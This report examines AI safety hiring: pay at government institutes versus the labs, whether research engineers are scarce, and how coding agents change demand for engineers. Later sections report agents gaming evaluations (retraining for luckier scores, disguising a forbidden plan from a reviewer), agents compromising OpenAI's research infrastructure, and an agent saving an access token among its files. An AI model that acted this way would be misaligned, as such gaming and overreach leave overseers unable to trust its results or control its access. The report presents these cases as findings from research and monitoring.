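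Influence is a stronger reason to take the government job for someone who thinks governments will decide how dangerous AI becomes. An AISI engineer who finds a way around a model's safeguards can brief officials as well as the developer. At a laboratory, the same discovery might lead to a better safeguard, but the company would decide how much to tell the government. The government job offers less to an engineer who expects companies to fix such problems themselves.

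The public good can also be a reason to take the higher salary. An engineer could join Anthropic, do safety work there, and give part of the difference in pay to organisations like METR. Anthropic offers to match some donations of equity. This reasoning fails if working at a laboratory helps make AI more dangerous, as some critics believe, or if good engineers are more useful to a government institute than the money would be.

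The best available evidence that such reasons persuade laboratory staff to move is that AISI's technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But AISI mentions these alumni to attract applicants, and it does not say how many there are or what they earned before. Some may have left because of a disagreement with their old employer, and others may have had enough equity not to worry about salary. This evidence also excludes people who turned AISI down. The share of candidates who reject its offers, and how many of them mention pay, would be more informative.

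Some staff may see low pay as a temporary cost. An engineer who earns £110,000 in government but could earn £260,000 at Anthropic gives up £300,000 before tax over a two-year "tour of duty". The engineer might recover part of that later if the experience leads to a better job.

Staff departures are limited evidence about pay. Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal have left senior research jobs at AISI, and the American centre has also lost staff. But in 2026 AISI moved between departments and the American centre had three directors in four months, and either disruption could have made people leave even if they were paid very well. High pay does not always keep people either, as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI showed.

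To separate pay from these other causes, the institutes would need to know where departing engineers went and what they earned there. An engineer leaving AISI for three times the salary, rather than for a university job, would be evidence that pay matters. Kratsios told Congress that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector, and the advertised salaries confirm this gap. His remark supports the idea that pay makes recruitment harder, but he did not say how many people had turned the centre down because of pay.

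## Whether safety research engineers are in short supply

An employer can reject hundreds of applicants for research engineering posts and still have posts to fill, so engineers may find it very hard to get into AI safety even while employers struggle to hire them. Whether engineers are scarce depends on how many applicants could do the work, how many of those the employer recognises as capable, and how many accept its offer.

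### Hundreds of applicants and an empty post

Suppose an institute has six posts and receives 400 applications, 20 of them from people who could do the job well. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The institute has four selection stages. No test is perfect, so each stage wrongly rejects a fifth of the good candidates who reach it. After all four, the number left is

$$20 \times 0.8^4 \approx 8.$$

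If the stages also reject everyone who couldn't do the job, the institute can make eight offers. Half the candidates take better-paid jobs elsewhere, so the institute hires four. Two posts stay empty even though the institute has rejected 392 people, including 12 good engineers.

The institute could fill all six posts by offering more money, so that six of the eight accept. It could also improve its tests so that each wrongly rejects only a tenth of the good candidates. That would leave about 13, and only half would need to accept. The posts could also be filled if 30 good engineers applied instead of 20. Another 400 applications from people who can't do the job would only take up the staff's time. An employer that complains of a talent shortage may instead have a problem with its pay or its tests.

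Counting good applicants can also make engineers look more plentiful than they are, because people apply to several employers at once. If five institutes have six posts each and the same 20 good engineers apply to all five, each institute has more than three good candidates for every post. But there are 30 posts in total, so at least ten will stay empty.

### Where candidates drop out

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team encourages applicants to send a note with their CV, with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they want to join. The note matters most for people who have never worked on safety, because a CV rarely shows whether someone takes extreme risks from AI seriously. Those who pass have a short screening interview, which has no standard coding puzzles and which the team designed so that heavy practice would not help much. Candidates who advance have about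 four remote interviews on a range of topics, followed by team-matching interviews. Google DeepMind says a "fairly small number" of people reach the four interviews and a "very small number" reach team matching, but it gives no figures.

Applicants for technical posts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) send a CV and a short written statement. According to its careers page, they then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews. For its Misuse Red Team in September 2026, AISI listed an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. AISI doesn't explain what each stage tests. Judging by the job requirements, the research interview probably tests whether candidates have their own ideas about what to study,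 the technical assessment whether they write clean code for experiments, and the behavioural interview whether they put the team's work before their own projects. Neither AISI nor Google DeepMind reports how many applicants fail at each stage.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, has published such figures for its search for a web engineer. Of 85 applicants, 48 got past the first review and 45 of those passed a screening interview. Ten of them dropped out before the next stage, a trial task, and only 8 of the 35 who took the task passed. CEA rejected 6% of candidates at the interview and 77% at the trial task. If the ten who dropped out would have passed at the same rate as the others, CEA lost about two suitable engineers because they dropped out. This was an older search for an ordinary web job, so a safety team's figures could be quite different.

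Much larger numbers are available for MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about 12 weeks. It is a training programme rather than an employer, but many fellows go on to work at the laboratories and institutes. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
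| Applied | 2,203 | – |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90% |
| Went on to apply to particular mentors | 804 | 40% |
| Got an invitation to a work test or interview | 519 | 65% |
| Appeared on at least one mentor's ranking | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

MATS offered places to 5.7% of applicants. More than that may have been good enough, because the fellowship has only about 120 places.

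The largest cut came after the first screening, when a language model scored the applications. For experimental research, the track most applicants chose, MATS combined the scores like this:

$$\text{Total} = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S, \qquad T = 0.50M + 0.30E + 0.20Q$$

The total score combines research skill, technical skill and soft skills. The technical score covers machine learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics, and software engineering makes up only about a tenth of the total.

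Suppose a senior software engineer scores 10 for software, 6 for machine learning, 5 for mathematics, 7 for soft skills and 3 for research, for a total of 5.0. A doctoral student who scores 4 for software, 7 for machine learning, 6 for mathematics, 6 for soft skills and 8 for research gets about 7.0. Favoring research skill is reasonable for a research fellowship, but this way of scoring could lead MATS to reject an engineer whom a laboratory would want to work on its infrastructure.

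MATS has also checked whether its earlier coding test picked the right people. In two successive groups of applicants, those who passed the bar for admission had outscored those who did not in about 70% of pairwise comparisons. But MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the scores did not predict how highly mentors later rated the fellows. The test may measure something that matters little in research. However, mentors rate only the people MATS admits, most of whom probably did well on the test, which makes any connection harder to detect. If employers use similar tests, some of the engineers they reject may be as good as those they hire.

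### What employers say they need

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. Their report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), describes three types of worker. Connectors develop new research directions by linking theory with experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. Amplifiers understand the research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

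A research engineer is usually closest to an Iterator, and Iterators were the type employers wanted most. Safety teams at the large laboratories had a backlog of experiments and hoped that experienced Iterators would clear it. Groups with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators first, followed by machine learning engineers. Groups of 10 to 30 people prioritized Amplifiers because they had begun to need managers. Few employers wanted another Connector, since most small groups were founded by one.

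The laboratories also set a very high standard for software skills, because a weak programmer could get lost in their huge codebases. The MATS team thought that a capable person from outside AI safety might need six months or more of extra training to become a useful Iterator. Employers therefore seem to have had enough applicants but too few who met their standard. However, MATS trains Iterators, so its conclusion that the field was paying too little attention to developing them also supported the case for its own work.

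In the last three months of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, whose main complaint was about supervision. He found plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them, even where there was money to hire. Suppose a group has two senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. Once it has six juniors, it can hire only someone who needs little help, so the next post may stay empty even if hundreds of juniors apply.

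Teichman also found that these employers trust a recommendation from somebody they know more than interviews, qualifications or papers, because a bad hire would take up a lot of their time. This makes it harder for a good engineer from outside the field to get in, even if she writes better code than anyone on the team, because nobody the team trusts has worked with her. A few larger organisations could have absorbed more people but did not have permission to increase their headcount.

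Laboratories often fill their more engineering-heavy safety jobs internally. Teichman distinguishes research jobs, which test new ideas, from implementation jobs, which put those ideas into a product without making the model worse at something else, such as coding. Implementation jobs usually require years of industry experience, and laboratories mostly choose engineers who already know the company's systems.

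Teichman describes his findings as impressions from interviews rather than measurements. Employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations he spoke to expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked. MATS also has an interest in these findings because it trains researchers, and it asked for donations in the same post.

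BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, heard similar complaints from more than ten hiring managers. According to its post *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, the managers wanted people who could lead work independently. For an engineer, that could mean making sound design decisions about a complex system, or turning a vague request into working software. The employers did not require years of experience in AI safety. They were small organisations that couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies, which probably explains part of their difficulty in finding people. The post ends by recommending BlueDot's own free course.

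Engineers do not appear among the hardest people to find in a survey by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that employers had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and Europeans who knew about AI. This is some evidence against a special shortage of engineers, but it isn't strong, because Barnes doesn't report how many of the 38 managers gave each answer or how many were trying to hire an engineer.

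### Vacancies and trainees

Job advertisements show which skills employers want but not how hard those skills are to find. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Zurek (2026) counted the AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board labels each posting with one or more of its most important skills. "AI companies" here means Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

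| Skill | All posts (3,654) | AI companies (645) | AISI (215) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 33% |
| Both research and software engineering | 10% | 17% | 21% |

Posts with both labels are the closest match to research engineering. The board listed 362 of them in three years, or about 120 a year. Information security was the most common label at the AI companies, appearing on 49% of posts, so many of their engineering vacancies were for security specialists.

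Many more people are in training than there are advertised posts. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a separate review of the published evidence from spring 2026, Zurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships during the year. If only one in ten could do a research engineer's job, there would still be 200 to 250 people for about 120 advertised posts. The one in ten is a guess, and the comparison probably exaggerates the competition, because some posts are not advertised and a three-year average hides any recent growth.

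Zurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though many admit less than 3% of applicants. The institute that rejected 392 applicants and still had two empty posts was in a similar position. She concludes that AI safety has plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones, especially research managers. Her review depends heavily on MATS and a few other organisations, as she points out, so its agreement with Teichman is not independent confirmation. She had also been in the field for only four months.

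If employers were short of good people, most fellows should find work. In an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme, MATS said about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. An earlier advertisement limited the claim to people who had graduated before 2025. The narrower claim is more believable because recent graduates have had less time to find a job.

Placement figures like this are hard to check. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 123 people replied, and MATS warns that they were disproportionately successful or still involved with the programme. "Working in AI safety" can also include independent research, which usually depends on a grant rather than a vacancy. After the spring 2024 programme, MATS followed up people who had extended their fellowships and found 61% working full-time on AI safety within five months, but a third of the group were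 doing independent research.

A high placement rate would still be weak evidence about the supply of ordinary engineers. MATS offers places to about one applicant in eighteen, and some of the people it selects would have found jobs without it. The rate suggests that employers want people who can pass a demanding selection process, but not that they would hire many of those who failed it.

### Are other people scarcer?

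Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run AI safety training programmes, argue that the people in shortest supply are generalists, such as programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders. In April 2026, they reported that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may get hundreds of applications but five or fewer from qualified people, and sometimes none. They counted about 300 fellows a year in programmes for non-research work, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 in research. They also think each additional researcher now helps less, especially outside the top 10%.

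This comparison is the most direct challenge to the idea that AI safety is short of engineers, but the dozens of qualified researchers may be largely the same people applying to every employer, so there could still be fewer of them than jobs. Kairos and Constellation also had something to gain, because they used the same post to launch a programme to train generalists. Their evidence comes from their own hiring, anecdotes from their networks and conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

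To the objection that some of those hundreds of applicants must be good enough, they reply that a programme manager has to know the field well enough to recognise which projects are worth running. An experienced accountant or lawyer, by contrast, can be hired without knowing anything about AI safety. This requirement for programme managers creates part of the shortage, and employers could relax it. OpenAI's request for four years of experience in AI safety has a similar effect on engineers applying to Safety Oversight.

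A smaller investigation found that the shortage of generalists was uneven. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) reports on seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from organisations that train people or work on policy. A small research organisation said it had solved its problem by hiring someone on a personal recommendation. Several interviewees thought that an experienced professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks, while professional judgement takes years to develop. One reader doubted that weeks would be enough. Another, who runs a career bootcamp, was surprised that senior people were scarce, because he had many experienced professionals looking for a way into the field. If he is right, employers and candidates are failing to find each other.

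Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, has argued for two other groups, Amplifiers and founders. On the podcast Into AI Safety he called Amplifiers the "low hanging fruit" for anyone trying to build up the field. His *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that the field gives researchers too much status compared with founders, which slows the growth of new organisations. Kidd is a founder himself and acknowledges the conflict of interest. Critics replied that large organisations can already absorb many people, and that an inexperienced founder is likely to choose the wrong problem. Zurek found no solid evidence on whether founders are scarce.

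A shortage of managers is also hard to separate from a shortage of engineers. If a group with six junior engineers and two overworked supervisors hires a research manager, it may be able to take on three more juniors whom it would otherwise have rejected. A new founder, however, needs experienced engineers immediately and has nobody to train juniors. More founders would therefore increase competition for senior engineers at first, even if their organisations later trained new ones.

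## What coding agents change in the demand for engineers

An employer that can't find enough engineers can also give some engineering work to coding agents. Whether safety teams then need fewer engineers depends on how much of the job agents can do and how many more experiments the teams run when each one takes less work. Agents have already changed how the laboratories choose engineers.

### Hiring tests that a model can pass

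Google DeepMind's safety team told applicants in 2026 that it mostly cares how productive they will be with strong coding agents. It expects few candidates to pass its engineering interviews without one. Someone who can give an agent a clear task and notice when the result is wrong is presumably more useful to the team than someone who writes excellent code slowly by hand.

Letting candidates use agents makes a hiring test harder to design, because any candidate can pass a test that an agent can pass alone. Tristan Hume, a lead on the Anthropic team that makes the company's models run faster, explains in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* how this forced him to replace a test twice. From early 2024, candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip and could use AI. More than 1,000 people completed the test, and Anthropic hired dozens of them. By May 2025, more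 than half would have done better by leaving the whole task to Claude. A new model, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost everyone within the time limit.

Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, made that the start of a second version and cut the time limit to two hours. The second version worked for several months. Then Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and matched the best human score within two hours. That score came from someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

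Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. He thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and he wanted candidates to work as they would in the job. Others suggested passing only people who did much better than Claude could alone. But candidates usually spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, so they would always be behind the model, and their best strategy might be to watch it work. Hume tried a harder problem from his own work, but Opus 4.5 solved that too when he gave it longer to reason. He settled on puzzles that allow only a tiny set of instructions and barely resemble the code models learn from. He was sorry to lose a test that resembled the real job.

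Stronger models have appeared since his January 2026 account, so the puzzles may no longer work either. They also test performance engineers rather than safety engineers. For other take-home tests, Anthropic generally requires candidates to work without AI unless the instructions allow it.

The AI Security Institute's rules on using AI in job applications mainly concern honesty. Applicants for its September red-team posts could use AI to help with the application, but every example had to be true and come from their own experience. The institute could withdraw an application if the applicant presented AI-generated ideas as their own. The advertisement included no rule on using AI in the technical assessment, so candidates would have to ask whether they could use an agent.

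Employers have good reason to test candidates both with and without an agent. An engineer who will work with agents every day should show that she can direct one, but she also has to recognise bad code when the agent reports that it works. An interviewer could ask her to build a small evaluation with an agent, then to find a hidden fault in a different program without one.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise in a particular field. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, managers noted a candidate's record with AI tools in about 5% of assessments for technical roles in 2024. That rate had tripled by 2026, but only to about 15%.

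### How much of the work agents do

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts the share of lines in production that the company can attribute to Claude. The figure is probably an underestimate, because the records have gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. But lines of code are a poor measure of work, since an engineer can spend a day finding a fault that takes one line to fix.

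The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

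*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives better evidence about safety work in particular. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that tried to correct ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, the agents had three to five benchmarks to improve, and the researchers kept another hidden from them.

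Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result where the other four could use it.

For all ten faults, the best method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark, and the gains persisted on larger models. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original deception score and a perfect one, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, with no chance to see its results and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

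The agents were also cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that the human researchers earned. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost

$$5 \times 48 \times \$4 = \$960,$$

or about as much as 6.4 hours of a researcher's time. This leaves out the GPUs and the people who built the benchmarks, the hidden tests and the monitor. That preparation mattered a great deal, because agents that trained against a single benchmark did not find methods that worked more generally.

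OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 6 September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reports that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person worked in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Ten hours of agent work on a failed attempt add as much to the total as ten hours on a useful experiment.

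Over six months, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Because OpenAI counted only successes, agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks alone. For example, if 60% of the tasks had succeeded and 55% of those had needed help, agents would have completed 27% alone.

Agents do much worse when nobody has defined success for them. Earlier tests of research engineering defined it in advance. METR's RE-Bench (2024), for example, compared agents with human experts on seven automatically scored problems under time limits. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one of them partly by AI Security Institute researchers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use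 and GPU time to work on each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled almost all of the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented GPUs that kept crashing, and needed a human to fix only one software fault. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

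The agents' judgement was much weaker. They dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their money for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which found better data and spent its whole budget in just over two days, but its paper had most of the same faults.

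Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without human help, which they disclose as a possible bias. The researchers plan to repeat the work with newer models, which may do better.

Still, models show a similar weakness in Anthropic's own data. The company asked models for the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

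### The headcount arithmetic

Suppose implementation, which here means writing, testing and debugging code, takes 60% of an engineer's time on a project. If agents make that part five times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes

$$0.40 + \frac{0.60}{5} = 0.52$$

or 52% of the former time. A team of ten engineers that used to finish 20 projects a year could now finish 38. If it still had only 20 to do, it would need 5.2 engineers. To keep all ten busy, the number of projects has to rise by a factor of $1/0.52$, or about 1.9.

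More generally, if implementation takes a share $p$ of the time and becomes $s$ times faster, the new time is

$$T = (1-p) + \frac{p}{s}.$$

Even if agents wrote all the code instantly, the other 40% of the work would remain, so projects could go at most 2.5 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's researchers claim that they produce four times as much. By the same law, if only implementation got faster, it must once have taken at least 75% of their time. If it took less, either agents also sped up other parts of the work or the researchers overestimated.

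The example assumes that checking takes no longer than before, which is unlikely when agents write most of the code. Suppose checking rises from 10% to 30% of the project's original time. The project then takes 72% as long as it used to, and the number of projects has to rise only 1.4-fold to keep everyone employed. If checking rose to 58% of the original time, agents would save no time.

### Why demand might fall

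Some safety work doesn't expand when it becomes cheaper. If a laboratory's rules require twelve tests on each new model, managers have no reason to run more just because the engineers have time. They could keep the same tests and hire fewer people. Agents that cost $4 an hour also make it harder to justify hiring an engineer for routine coding.

In April 2026, about a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers and a fifth of its software managers reported that they were hiring less because of AI, according to Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*. Junior hires had fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires since early 2025.

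Anthropic hired more technical staff over the period and tripled in size in a year, so these figures don't show that it needs fewer engineers overall. If it hired three times as many technical staff, a 9% junior share would be as many people as the earlier 27%. A fast-growing company may also prefer experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI. The figures cover all technical departments, so the safety teams may be different.

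Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the agents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, when the company was expected to go public within weeks. However, the study also reported a drop in junior hiring, which a company that wanted only good publicity might have left out.

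A fall in junior hiring could worsen the shortage of experienced supervisors. Agents can do much of the work that juniors used to learn from, so a team that stops hiring juniors may save money for a few years and then struggle to replace its senior engineers.

### Why demand might rise

When experiments take less work, more of them are worth running. Safety teams at the large laboratories already had a backlog in 2024, and agents can also make possible some work that nobody would have attempted. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a type of error in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, far longer than a manager would normally allow.

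OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026 the number per person was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, although OpenAI's computing power grew a lot in that time. Hume reported that Anthropic still needed more strong engineers even after its models had beaten most applicants at his test. He was recruiting when he wrote this, but the growth in the company's technical hiring supports his claim.

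However, experiments also need computing power, which makes it harder for demand for engineers to rise. If an experiment costs $40,000 in engineers' time and $20,000 in computing, cutting the engineering time to 52% of what it was lowers the total cost by 32%, to $40,800. To keep all its engineers busy, the team then has to run 1.9 times as many experiments. Its spending on engineers stays the same, but its spending on computing nearly doubles, so its total budget has to rise by 31%.

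If its budget stays the same, the team can afford only 1.47 times as many experiments and needs 24% fewer engineers. A laboratory might find the extra money, but the American government centre, whose budget has not grown for three years, probably could not. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also list computing power for experiments among the possible limits on how much AI speeds up research. They think human labour could be another limit if agents can do some parts of research but not others. In that case, demand would be strongest for engineers who can do the parts that agents can't.

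### Why the work might shift

Those parts include checking results, designing tasks and containing agents.

Anthropic has found that human review has become a bottleneck because agents write code faster than people can review it. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees respond by building tools to monitor the agents. They now spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than twice the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny.

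Research needs especially careful checking because an agent can get a good score without a good method. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 (2.4%) of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. In 26 of these cases, the agent retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Even a low rate matters because anyone who picks the best of many attempts is more likely to pick one that cheated or got lucky. One of the repeat runs reached the top three for its fault.

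Some problems are harder to catch. For all ten faults in Chen's study, the models scored lower on an instruction-following test after training, by about 10 to 12 points for half of the faults. The methods still passed because the test had only 200 questions, too few to show whether a drop of that size was real. Someone has to decide whether such a loss would matter in a product and, if so, write a larger test.

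People also still do most of the task design. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen's team read about 25 of its questions and 25 answers themselves. Better agents make tasks harder to design, because they solve old tasks and find loopholes in new ones. METR already has too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely.

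Containment became urgent at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran isolated environments for training, then restored it with many more restrictions, and research teams had to rebuild their procedures around them. Kirgis and colleagues saw a smaller lapse, in which an agent saved an access token, which works like a password, among its project files. Google DeepMind's safety team expects to depend soon on its control measures, which are safeguards meant to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned, and wants to test them more realistically.

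More code also creates ordinary infrastructure work. The number of code changes that Anthropic accepts each day grew more than tenfold, until the system for storing and combining them became the company's biggest development bottleneck. Anthropic took five months to replace that system with one of its own.

But agents can take over some of this work too. An automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's chatbot website. At OpenAI, researchers now ask their colleagues for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. Chen's team used Claude Opus 4.8 to check code that the same model had written. Engineers who move into checking might therefore find that agents do most of it within a few years.

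Safety teams have a reason to keep people involved for longer than other software teams do. A team studying whether a model deceives people can't rely on that model, or a closely related one, for the answer. It needs some checks that don't depend on the model's honesty, such as hidden tests or a person reading the raw transcripts. Of the three forecasts, a shift in the work has the most direct evidence so far, although most of that evidence comes from companies that sell agents.

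### What would tell the forecasts apart

Job advertisements will not settle how coding agents affect demand for engineers, because a lack of vacancies, like the American centre's in September 2026, could as easily result from a flat budget or a change of leadership. A laboratory could provide much better evidence by publishing each year how many engineers its safety teams have, how many projects they finish, and how many hours an engineer spends on each part of a project.

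In the example where a project takes 52% of the time it used to, the team needs fewer engineers if the number of finished projects rises less than 1.9-fold, and more if it rises by more than that. Anthropic's engineers were saving about five times as many code changes as six months earlier, according to NDTV, but this isn't a measure of growth in finished projects, because one project can take ten changes or a thousand.

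The share of time engineers spend on checking could also mislead. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, including 10 hours of checking. If agents cut the total to 52 hours and checking still takes 10, the share rises from 10% to 19% even though engineers aren't checking more. A real shift would show up as more hours of checking, task design or containment per project.

Data on how often people have to step in would also help. If OpenAI's agents began to finish most day-long tasks without help, each engineer could supervise more of them, and the 40% of the job assumed to be fixed in the arithmetic would start to shrink. Repeating the study by Kirgis and colleagues would test the harder part, research judgement. If the original authors began to accept the agents' papers, agents would be taking over that judgement as well as coding, and the case for a lasting shift would be much weaker.

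That could happen quickly if AI starts to speed up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress with an index of model capabilities. They calculate that if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive, AI progress would keep accelerating without extra people or computing power for training. They roughly estimate that the productivity gain per point has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been rising.
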